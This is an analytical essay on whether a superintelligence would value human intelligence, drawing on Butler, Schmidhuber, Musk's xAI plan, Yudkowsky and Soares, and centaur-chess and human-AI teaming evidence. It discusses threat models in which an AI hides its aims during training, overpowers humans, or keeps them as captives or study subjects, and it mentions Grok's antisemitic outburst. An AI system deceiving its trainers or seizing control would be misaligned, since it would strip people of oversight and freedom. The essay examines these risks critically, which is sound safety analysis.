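# Would a superintelligence value human intelligence, as something to trade with or learn from?

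## The argument from usefulness and what it has to show

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. People who think such an AI system is possible have long asked what would become of humans once it existed. One hopeful answer is that it would keep humans around because it would want their ideas, the data they produce or the gains from trading with them. Critics reply that a mind so far ahead of humans would get very little from them.

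No superintelligence exists. In November 2026 Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* described it as still hypothetical, with no agreed technical threshold for its arrival, and noted that current AI systems can solve advanced mathematics problems but still make basic errors in projects with many steps. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that it "is arriving". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* objects to executives who now apply the word to AI in general. Whether people would still be useful is a hard question only for superintelligence in the strict sense, because people can plainly still help an AI that beats them at some tasks and fails at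 others.

The capability gap is how far the AI's ability exceeds that of humans at a given task. The gap can be enormous at one task and zero at another, and humans are most likely to be useful where it is small. For a superintelligence, it would by definition be large at nearly every task. Wang imagines one "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", though no existing scale gives that number an exact meaning.

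### Why usefulness would matter

Much research on AI safety aims at alignment, the degree to which an AI's goals include what is good for humans. Alignment is hard to achieve and to check. Thompson (2025) points out in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that designers cannot yet reliably detect when and why even simple AI systems pursue certain subgoals, and that an advanced system may have reasons to hide its aims during training. Usefulness is attractive as a protection because it would not require an AI to care about humans. A shopkeeper who dislikes his customers still serves them because he needs their money. If usefulness protected humans in the same way, they could survive a failure of alignment.

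Usefulness may already protect people from their own institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the institutions cannot run without human labour and thinking. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Consumers, who have money mainly because they can do useful work, account for around 70 per cent of spending. The protection is far from complete, since states have seized property and carried out genocides while still depending on people. But on this account, dependence left people with some influence and caused systems that failed to meet basic needs to collapse eventually.

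Kulveit and colleagues offer this as a warning, since AI could remove the dependence. But the hopeful argument needs the same premise, that being needed protects people while it lasts. The evidence for this premise is imperfect because people staff these institutions, and many of them care about other people. History therefore offers no case in which need alone protected people.

### Butler's machines

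The hope that machines would treat people well because they need them is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer, expressed it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that appeared in the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants and animals, and he predicted that people would one day become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on humans as humans depend on the lower animals. He expected machines to need people to feed and repair them, to deliver their young, and to bury their dead or make the corpses into new machines. If mankind died out, he argued, the machines would be at least as badly off as the people of Great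 Britain would be if every other animal in the country died and foreign trade stopped.

None of these services is intellectual. Butler's humans work as midwives, stokers and mechanics, and he expected the machines' own self-regulating power to serve them as intellect has served the human race. The modern hope that an AI would value human thinking therefore assumes more than Butler did. He expected the machines to depend on humans only until they developed reproductive organs of their own. He thought that day very remote but allowed that it might come, because people would want it: "there is nothing which our infatuated race would desire more". The letter is also hard to read as reassurance because it ends with a call for war to the death against every machine.

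In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler attributes to other people the hope that machines will treat humans well if humans are useful to them. In the chapter *The Machines*, the fictional author of a treatise reports that many of his countrymen see no cause for anxiety about man's happiness "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". They expect the machines to rule "with a rod of iron", but hold that slaves are tolerably happy if they have good masters. They add that the change will come too gradually for anyone to resent it, and that most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. These optimists openly accept that humans would be treated kindly but would not be free, and that the kindness would last only as long as humans stayed profitable. The treatise's author has "nothing in common" with people who reason like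 this, and his book leads the country to destroy its machinery.

### Five conditions

Between "the machines need us" and "the machines will treat us well" there are several steps that Butler's optimists pass over. In full, the argument from usefulness has to show five things about a superintelligence:

1. The AI wants something that human minds supply.
2. It cannot get that thing more cheaply from a substitute, such as another AI, a simulation or a machine.
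3. Getting it requires living humans in good conditions, so that records, copies or captives would not do.
4. The AI would pay for it and not take it.
5. All this stays true as the AI improves.

"Wants" in condition (1) means only that the AI's goals lead it to seek the thing out, and implies nothing about feelings. It is less obvious what that thing might be. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) doubts that a far more intelligent system would see human cognitive achievement as humanity's "unique asset", and suspects that it could outdo human art and philosophy too. He suggests instead bodily and emotional experience, such as falling in love or enjoying a meal, which a machine might be unable to reproduce. This is speculation, as he says of much of the paper. It would also be a different argument, because human intelligence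 would hardly matter to the AI if it valued humans for their experiences.

Condition (2) depends on what the AI would have to give up under each option, so the size of the capability gap does not settle it. When an AI works on one problem, it uses compute (the computing hardware and power that AI systems run on) that it could have used on another. An AI could therefore be better than every living mathematician and still gain by leaving some of the mathematics to them. Economists call this principle comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up the least of other goods to make it, even if it is worse at making everything. The principle makes some trade possible between very unequal parties, but it does not guarantee the weaker party enough to live on.

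Condition (3) matters because being valuable to others does not guarantee being treated well. As Van Belle notes, people value rhinoceroses for their horn and sharks for their fins, but neither animal benefits. For usefulness to protect humans, the AI must want something that people produce only when they are alive and reasonably healthy, and perhaps only when they are content.

Condition (4) concerns the terms of the exchange. A stronger party that needs something from a weaker one can often just take it. But Thompson argues that even an AI that gives human welfare no weight might prefer to trade, for instance if humans could punish theft or would stop producing afterwards. Condition (5) is the one Butler expresses with "so long as". *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that exchange with an AI that does not care about humans can keep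 them better off than they would be without it only while the AI's independence from them stays below a certain level.

If any of the five fails, usefulness stops protecting humans, or protects them only for a time. The AI would not necessarily harm them. Van Belle thinks that a sufficiently advanced system could get energy and materials elsewhere, perhaps in space, and could keep humans happy using negligible resources. These are reasons to expect tolerance or generosity, but an AI would be generous only if it cared about people at least a little. According to the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligence, AI is unlikely to care about humans "even a small amount". The site's *Resources for Chapter 5* gives this as one of its two central points.

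### A published proof and the next idea

Much of the appeal of condition (1) comes from treating two things humans can offer as one. The first is recorded human knowledge, which is what people have already written, made or measured. The second is continuing human thought, which is what living people would go on to think, judge or discover.

Once a mathematician has published a proof, an AI can copy it and keep it for good. The AI then doesn't need the author in order to use the proof, even if the proof is very valuable to it and nobody else could have found it. But the mathematician's next idea hasn't been written down yet. To get it, the AI must either leave the mathematician alive and able to work or find a substitute that would reach the same idea or a better one.

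Only people's continuing thought can therefore give an AI a lasting reason to keep them alive. Recorded knowledge meets condition (1) but fails condition (3), because the AI needs only the record. The claim that today's AI systems learned nearly everything from human writing, whether or not it is true, is about the record. It may suggest a debt, and Van Belle imagines a future AI scoring how much humanity helped to bring it about. But he has low confidence that an AI would feel obliged to its makers. Gratitude is also a moral motive, so an argument that relies on it again rests on the hope that the AI cares about people, not on their usefulness.

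In practice, it is getting harder to separate human contributions from those of AI. Common Dreams reported in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, while working with the company's chatbot Claude. The claim was unverified at the time. If the proof is correct, someone will still have to work out how much of it came from Alpöge and whether Claude could have found it without him.

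### Alive, well treated, free

People who say that an AI would "keep us around" can mean at least three things: that humans would stay alive, that they would live in health and comfort, or that they would be free to run their own affairs and have a real say in what happens to them. Each can occur without the next. Butler's domesticated humans, for example, are alive and well fed but have no freedom.

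A table that Van Belle adapts from the physicist Max Tegmark grades several such futures from the human point of view. The "zookeeper" scenario, in which the AI keeps some humans alive and to an extent cares for them, gets a "very bad". The "benevolent dictator" scenario, in which it governs humans for their own benefit, gets a "good", though many readers would grade it lower. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar distinction within the economy. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, but lose their influence over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food and shelter in a world that is nominally rich.

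The five conditions support some of these outcomes better than others. An AI that needed living human minds, and couldn't get the same thing elsewhere with fewer resources, would have a reason to keep some people alive, but the number could be far fewer than eight billion. It would have a reason to treat them well only if good treatment improved what they supplied. Freedom is the hardest outcome to support, because the AI would have to do better by dealing with people who can refuse than by managing people who can't.

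Van Belle argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to enslave anyone, since robots do physical work better and it would not need forced intellectual labour. But the same reasoning weakens the argument from usefulness, because an AI that does not need forced human thinking may not need voluntary human thinking either.

### The objection

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case against in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of their website. They grant that humans are useful for many things, but argue that keeping people happy, healthy and free would almost never be the most efficient way to solve a problem.

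The objection is that, of the five conditions, a growing capability gap defeats (2) first and then the rest. Suppose that an AI wants new mathematics. While the gap is small, it asks mathematicians, because its own attempts are worse or use more resources. As it improves, its attempts get better and use fewer resources, but a human being needs the same food, land and energy as before. At some point a substitute becomes the better choice. The AI may want new mathematics as much as ever, so condition (1) can still hold, but humans no longer supply it. The AI then has no reason to maintain the conditions in which mathematicians think well, and nothing left to pay them for. If it has meanwhile become strong enough to take what it likes, condition (4) may fail for a second reason.

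This is a strong argument, but it makes two assumptions that need checking. The first is that the substitute will cost less than the human at every task that matters. Comparative advantage is a reason to check the actual costs. The second is that an AI won't be able to overpower humans well before it can do without their thinking. If that order were reversed, as it might be, (4) would fail while (2) still held, and the danger would be captivity more than neglect. Some of this can already be tested. Chess programs overtook the best human players long ago, so we can check whether a human partner still improves their play.

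## An AI that seeks knowledge: Schmidhuber, xAI and humans as data

Condition (1) requires something that an AI wants and human minds supply, and knowledge is the obvious candidate. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* argues that every rational agent wants knowledge because understanding the world helps it pursue its goals, whatever they are. An AI that wanted knowledge only as a means would stop studying humans once the results no longer helped with its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to work this way. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page of their website, they argue that an AI can estimate how useful a piece of information would be and investigate accordingly, without enjoying discovery.

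People who expect an AI to save humanity because it seeks knowledge usually assume that it would want knowledge for its own sake. Even if someone built such an AI, it would still need a reason to get its knowledge from living people.

### A reward for simpler explanations

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who did early and influential work on neural networks, has a precise account of what such an AI would want. In his theory, a learner records everything it observes and tries to store that record in as few bits as possible. A symmetrical face takes fewer bits than a lopsided one, because the learner can store one half and note that the other is its mirror image. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), Schmidhuber proposes that data are beautiful to a learner if it can compress them well, and interesting if it is getting better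 at compressing them.

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) uses falling apples as an example. Suppose a film of them takes up a million bits. A learner that discovers Newton's law of gravity can predict most of each fall, so it might need only 200,000 bits for the same film. Its reward for the discovery is the 800,000 bits saved. More films of apples then earn it very little until it finds a better law, as Einstein did. The learner gets no reward from television static, which contains no pattern to find.

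Schmidhuber thought that an AI with this goal would do science and appreciate art. According to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, he concluded that it would find humans fascinating, since they produce both, and would protect them. On this view, the AI would value the new theories and paintings that people continue to produce.

The theory gives a reason to doubt that this interest would last. A learner is rewarded only while it is getting better at compressing something, which is why Schmidhuber (2008) calls data only "temporarily interesting". In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs would be "super interested in us" as long as they did not understand life and civilisation, but that in the long run they would care much more about other AIs. He told the consultancy BCG, in *Looking into the Future of Artificial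 Intelligence*, that AIs would not be so interested in "frogs and humans and ants".

He was still optimistic, but for a different reason. Space has far more sunlight than the Earth, so he expected AIs to move away, and he pointed out that people have no desire to exterminate frogs. He was hoping that AIs would be indifferent to humans and live elsewhere, which doesn't require humans to be useful. That hope is not very secure, since he admitted that people have wiped out many species by accident. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he also said that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed".

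Yudkowsky raised a different objection with Schmidhuber after a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. A simple program can turn a short number, the seed, into a long stream of digits that looks random. An AI could build a device that printed a million such digits and then revealed the seed. The AI could then replace the million digits with the seed and the program, a huge gain in simplicity. By building vast numbers of these devices, it could get far more of what it wanted than human scientists and artists would ever provide.

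A defender of Schmidhuber could answer that his proposal rewards improvements in the learner's methods. If so, a device that repeated one trick would presumably stop producing reward once the learner knew to look for the seed. But the AI could build devices whose hidden rules were new each time and just hard enough for it to learn, whereas humans produce art and science slowly and at a human level of difficulty. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) makes the general point, which he credits to Rayhawk, that not everything "interesting" by Schmidhuber's definition interests humans.

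### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023. Dezeen reported that its stated goal was to understand "the true nature of the universe". Musk presented this goal as a safety plan. That July, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together were probably less interesting than humanity. According to NBC San Diego, he preferred a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI to one with morality programmed into it, because programming morality requires someone to make moral judgements for everybody.

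The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* describes a video that circulated in early 2026, in which Musk again said that a maximally curious AI would be the safest kind. But he does not treat curiosity as a guarantee of safety. Népszava's *Elon Musk* notes that in a later interview he did not withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) got the impression that Musk was not very worried about whether humans survived, so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz is a harsh critic of Musk's ideas on alignment, so his reading may be uncharitable.

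Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, also has a more conventional reason to move quickly. Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială* reports that he gave a speech to the staff of Cursor AI, a firm he had just bought. He told them that people would not be able to control AI, so SpaceXAI had to build technology to control it automatically before its rivals did.

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) argues that a maximally curious AI would be dangerous. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI that found humans interesting might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest, as researchers did when they built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what happened, and went back to less pleasant experiments. Alexander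 also worries that the AI might be curious about the wrong part of us. It might grow human fingers in vats if the way fingerprints form turned out to be the least predictable thing about humans.

He also doubts that anyone could give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Developers can reward a system for behaving in ways that look curious, but they can't tell exactly which goal it has learned. It might come to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2025 incident in which xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk had asked for a truth-seeking system and did not get one, though a chatbot's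 misbehaviour is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

### Symmetry and hens

Yudkowsky and Soares think that Schmidhuber and Musk make the same mistake, and that attractive words such as "truth" and "beauty" make it easy to miss. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they use a more neutral word and consider an AI that prizes symmetry. This AI could get more symmetry by rearranging the atoms in human bodies, or by turning cities into factories that make symmetrical objects, than by keeping humans. That holds even though human bodies are roughly symmetrical and humans manufacture many car wheels, which a hopeful person could give as reasons for the AI to keep them.

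Suppose next that the AI has a peculiar idea of symmetry, which humans satisfy better than anything else could. People alive today would still not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could clone the best of them or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them move around if storing them took fewer resources.

Hens are the real case behind this argument. They satisfy condition (2) for now, because people have no more efficient way to make eggs. Factory farms keep them in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have bred hens to lay faster, and they have bred meat chickens with breasts so large that some of the birds cannot walk. People who press for better treatment do so because they care about chickens, and wanting cheap eggs would never lead them to do it. An animal can also stop being useful. Several start-ups,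 for example, are trying to make beef without cows.

The example of the hens shows convincingly that being hard to replace does not bring good treatment when hens keep laying eggs even if treated badly. The claim that an AI would find something better than humans is more of a prediction. It depends on the AI being able to rearrange matter easily and wanting as much as possible of whatever it values. An AI that wanted only a modest amount, or had not yet worked out how to build the alternatives, might leave people alone for a long time.

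The comparison also fails for anything that captivity would spoil. A caged hen still lays good eggs, but people behave differently in captivity, so an AI that wanted to learn how free people live would need some free people to watch.

### Can an AI know humans without watching them?

*AI Needs Us?*, a post by Tom Dekan on the forum LessWrong, starts from a similar assumption, that a superintelligence wants to maximise its knowledge. Dekan argues that no model of humanity, however good, could contain everything there is to know about humanity, so the AI would need humanity itself. His argument relies on two technical ideas.

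The first is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a million digits that repeats "01" has very low complexity, because one line of code can print "01" half a million times. A million digits that record coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. Dekan suggests that a human life, with every moment and thought written down as data, may be more like the coin tosses, so any complete description of it might have to be as long as the record itself.

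The second is computational irreducibility, an idea he takes from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, which concerns the number of steps a prediction takes. Some processes have shortcuts. You can work out what weekday it will be in a million days from the remainder after dividing by seven, without counting through the days. Other processes seem to have no shortcut. One example starts with a row of white squares with one black square in the middle, and adds new rows beneath it by a fixed rule. A new square is black if the square above and to its left is black, or if at least one of the squares directly above and above to the right is black, but not if both conditions hold. Over the first five rows, the middle square goes black, black, white, black, black. The rule fits into one line of code, so the pattern has a very low Kolmogorov complexity. But nobody has found a real shortcut to the colour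 of the middle square in row one million, so as far as anyone knows, you have to work through the rows.

Dekan thinks human society is probably irreducible too. He adds an example from chaos theory, where tiny causes grow into large effects. To predict the ninth collision on a billiard table, you would have to allow for the gravitational pull of a person standing beside it.

This is a plausible argument against perfect prediction. Nobody has proved that societies are irreducible, but no AI could measure every person exactly, and small errors would grow. But irreducibility only stops a simulation from skipping steps, so a fast computer could still take them sooner than people do. The simulated people would gradually diverge from the real ones, but they would still show what people of that kind might do, and that might be enough for an AI seeking general truths about humans. Dekan answers that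 a rough model could miss a small, unpredictable innovation or a cultural shift, and that rare events often matter most in complex systems.

He also raises an ethical problem, using an example from the novelist Iain M. Banks. A simulation detailed enough to be accurate might contain conscious people, and switching it off would kill them. That risk would restrain an AI that objected to killing, but such an AI would already have a reason to spare humans.

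The argument is weaker on why predicting humans would be worth the resources it takes. Weather is also impossible to predict exactly, but nobody would keep a storm going just to learn how it ends. One of the post's critics made this point with pi. The only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so on Dekan's reasoning an AI bent on maximal learning would build ever larger computers to do so, and it could make them out of the atoms in human bodies. Dekan replied that an AI must value learning about increasingly complex things to become superintelligent at all, and would therefore prefer humanity to pi.

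It is hard to see why a superintelligence must value complexity for its own sake. Learning helps with almost any goal, so a system could become very capable without that value. Giving an AI that value would also be dangerous. By Kolmogorov's measure, random noise is as complex as data can be, and Alexander warns that an AI with such a definition might eventually replace humans with noise.

Another comment in the same exchange makes a more general objection. Before life appeared, there were only rocks and stars to study, but once an agent can create new things, what already exists matters much less. The most interesting things will be those that someone designs to be interesting, and nobody designed humanity for that. This also answers Musk's argument, which compares humans with planets and asteroids as they are now, when the relevant comparison is with everything an AI could make out of the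 same matter.

### The only evolved civilisation on record

An AI couldn't use things it had designed to study how intelligent life develops without a designer. Humanity is the only evolved civilisation that anyone has observed. Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) argue in *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* that humans would be the most advanced general intelligences on the planet apart from the superintelligences themselves, probably different enough to be worth studying, and also the AIs' origin. One commenter on Dekan's post suggested a practical motive for studying humans. An AI might one day meet other AIs in space and want to predict how they and the civilisations that built them would behave. It could run simulations, but it would need some real humans to calibrate them.

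This is the best version of the argument from curiosity. The AI wants something, so condition (1) holds, and at first it has no good substitute. But it would need very few people to learn about average behaviour. A random sample of about 10,000 is enough to estimate the share of humanity that does a certain thing to within about one percentage point. With a million people the error falls to about a tenth of a point, and studying the other eight billion would add almost nothing.

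Dekan's point about rare events is a reason to keep more people. A group of a million would probably include no one with a talent that appears once in ten million births, but about 800 such people should be alive today. Large cities and scientific communities also need large populations. An AI interested in civilisations might therefore keep many millions of people. It might also prefer many separate societies, because it couldn't learn from one case which parts of human history were accidents. The commenter who proposed calibration imagined thousands of planets where real people live under a sky that is fake beyond a certain distance.

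How they lived would depend on how the AI studied them. Isaksen and colleagues compare the possibilities to the ways humans amuse themselves with animals, from birdwatching and fish tanks to hunting and bullfighting. An AI that resembled a birdwatcher would leave people free, since interference would spoil what it wanted to see. For the same reason, it might not help them. Preventing a war or famine would destroy data on how evolved civilisations behave. The people would also have no bargaining power. Condition (4) is about whether the AI would pay for what it wants, but it can watch people without paying them or asking their permission. If they didn't know about the observer, they couldn't threaten to stop cooperating.

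It is also unclear whether the AI would need to keep watching humans. The most useful evidence for predicting other civilisations would be the history of how an evolved species came to build a superintelligence. That history would be over by the time the AI existed, and humans would already have recorded much of it. People living under the AI's management would be a poor example of an undisturbed civilisation. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that cared about its history might simply preserve human brains, or keep a digital file of how our atoms used to be arranged. Even the commenter who thought that simulations would need real humans expected that need to end once the AI had successfully calibrated the simulations.

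Caution might make the AI keep some people anyway. One of Van Belle's proposed principles for superior minds is that they would guard older species in case a quality they could not recreate was lost. This seems sensible because extinction is permanent and an AI might not know in advance what it would later want to learn. But a small population would be enough for this purpose, and frozen embryos with machines to raise them might be too. The AI would also have to think of the precaution in time. A contributor to *Curiosity as a Solution to AGI Alignment*, another LessWrong discussion, worries that it might not realise people were interesting until after it had destroyed them.

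### Experience instead of intelligence

Van Belle suggests that an AI might value human experience because a machine may be unable to reproduce it. This avoids some of the difficulties above. If he is right, condition (2) could hold no matter how intelligent the AI became, and a wide capability gap would not count against humans, since someone of ordinary intelligence can appreciate a sunset as well as a genius can.

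But nobody knows whether machines are incapable of such experiences, and an AI that could grow biological tissue might be able to give them to itself. Van Belle says the quality, depth and intensity of human experience would matter, not the quantity, which is a reason to keep a few people rather than billions. Those people wouldn't have to be happy, since he lists heartbreak and crying among the things an AI might covet, along with laughter and deep peace. He hopes people would respond by becoming better versions of themselves, and adds that AI might use virtual reality or biological enhancement to take human experience far beyond its present limits. An AI that valued only intensity could intensify people's experiences whether or not it was good for them, as farmers bred chickens for size whether or not it was good for the chickens.

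## Chess and Go: what human players add to stronger programs

Machines have been better than people at chess for longer than at almost any other demanding mental task. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years programs on ordinary desktop computers could beat anyone. Chess has tested condition (2) ever since, because the program playing alone is the substitute for the human partner.

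On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that human-AI chess teams play better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. They add that doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients less well than the AI alone. The claim about chess was wrong in 2005 but is probably close to correct today.

### From freestyle teams to drawn championships

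After his defeat, Kasparov proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults a program but chooses the moves. Freestyle tournaments later allowed any combination of people and computers. Players call a human-computer team a centaur.

The best-known freestyle tournament took place online in 2005. The entrants included teams of grandmasters and two Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware with 16 and 32 processors. Neither Hydra reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. Their American ratings were 1685 and 1398, far below grandmaster level. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three computers for analysis. Kasparov made the event famous in an essay excerpted in the blog post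 *the chess master and the computer* (2010). He wrote that teams of humans and machines had dominated even the strongest computers.

This is the best chess evidence for the hopeful side, but the amateurs can't have won through superior chess knowledge. They were presumably better at running the programs and deciding which one to trust. The human advantage was also less clear than the story suggests. A team running Hydra hardware won the next tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to check moves from all eight tournaments in the series, which ran until 2008, and from games that programs of the period had played alone. Freestyle players filled 85 of the top 100 places in a ranking by how often each player or program chose Stockfish's preferred move, but they did not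 quite match the programs on average error size.

By February 2010 the mathematician Timothy Chow thought the partnership between human players and chess programs was already becoming a thing of the past. He wrote in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* (Chow, 2010) that the amount a human could contribute "keeps shrinking".

The advantage of centaurs (humans playing with the help of programs) over unaided programs had shrunk but not disappeared by 2014. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reported on a tournament he was directing. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against unaided programs and led by 53.5 points to 42.5. By the standard formula for chess ratings, that score corresponds to an advantage of about 40 rating points. Some of the lead may have been luck, and the centaurs had the white pieces, which move first, in 54 of the games. Nickel thought that humans helped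 by comparing programs, analysing critical positions more deeply and choosing between moves that a program rated as equal. They also used up some of their teams' time and made mistakes in operating the software.

Forty rating points from a human partner would not make up for a program about 240 points weaker. In July 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played Stockfish 5, rated 3290, with help from Rybka, a 2008 program rated about 3050. Naroditsky (2014), in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, describes losing the first two games. In the second he rejected one of Rybka's suggestions and turned out to be right. Much later, tired from defending, he lost the game by quickly playing a move that Rybka briefly ranked first. He wrote that he would never have played it if he had given the position any thought.

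Three years later, another freestyle tournament offered $20,000 in prizes. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a player who posts as Ozymandias agreed that a centaur was still stronger than a program but called the gap between the top centaurs and the best programs "negligible". The player wrote that playing as a centaur had become "more a question of style than one of strength". In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, the same player put the draw rate at 89 per cent.

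Correspondence chess gives humans more time to contribute, because players have days for each move and may use any program they like. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls a game from 2017 in which he played a new move on turn 12. Programs had missed it because, unless they searched deeply, it seemed to lose a piece. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position a month later and played a different move. Edwards says everything changed when programs began to use neural networks. He won the 32nd world championship with only two victories, one of them due to a clerical error.

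Edwards thought the main remaining hope for humans was slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked together. He tried this in the final and needed 37 moves to make his opponent advance a single pawn. The next stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

The next final ended in August 2025, with ten people sharing the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten the result of a player's death during the event.

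So humans added real strength in 2005, perhaps a little in 2014 and almost none by 2017. There is less evidence that they now make a program play worse. A person who accepted every suggestion would play as well as the program, so a human can do worse only by wrongly overruling it or making a practical mistake. Such mistakes matter when nearly every game is a draw. Thomas Zipproth, who built a library of opening moves for computers, warned in the discussion of the 2017 tournament that mouse slips and lost connections would otherwise dominate the results.

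The draws in correspondence chess are weaker evidence against the value of human input than they seem. Perfect chess is almost certainly a draw, and once both sides play nearly perfectly, even an excellent adviser has nothing to improve. The results could therefore mean that humans have no useful ideas left, or only that the play can't get much better. Nobody is close to perfect performance in medicine or engineering.

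### Good moves that nobody can pick out

A weaker player may be right in some positions where a stronger one is wrong. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, measured how much a team could gain from this. They paired Maia, a program trained only on human games to play like a good amateur, with Leela, which had learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves.

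At first the partners were almost equally strong. Playing alone against a version of Stockfish, Maia scored 40 per cent and Leela 35 per cent, with a draw counting as half a win. When the manager was a much stronger chess program, the team scored up to 50 per cent. With a manager that had never been taught chess, but had learned from the results of games when to follow each partner's suggestions, the team scored 54 per cent. It scored 80 per cent when the manager could play out both suggestions against a copy of the actual opponent before choosing.

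The two realistic managers did worse as Leela grew stronger. In the more unequal teams, they did no better than Leela playing alone, while the manager that could look ahead still did considerably better. Maia's move was still sometimes the better one, but the realistic managers couldn't identify when.

If this is true of people, a wide capability gap might leave some of their ideas valuable but very hard to find, though a superintelligence might be better at finding them. But the manager that could look ahead also had access to its opponent's replies in advance, so it might have gained a good deal from any second source of reasonable moves. The "human" in this experiment was Maia, a program that plays in a human way because it learned from recorded games. An AI could run Maia to get a human-like opinion about chess without asking a living player.

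### Doctors, hotel reviews and birds

Outside games, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments on how well people work with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, for a total of 370 comparisons.

Each result is given as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But the combination did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

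The average combines two opposite results. When the human was better alone, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the human, but when the AI was better alone, adding the human produced a loss of 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

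Combining people with AI lowered performance on tasks where people had to choose between fixed options. On tasks such as writing or making images, it produced a small average gain, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The same researchers later repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the October 2026 version covers 420 papers. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so errors may remain, but the result agrees with the earlier one. Combinations did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task.

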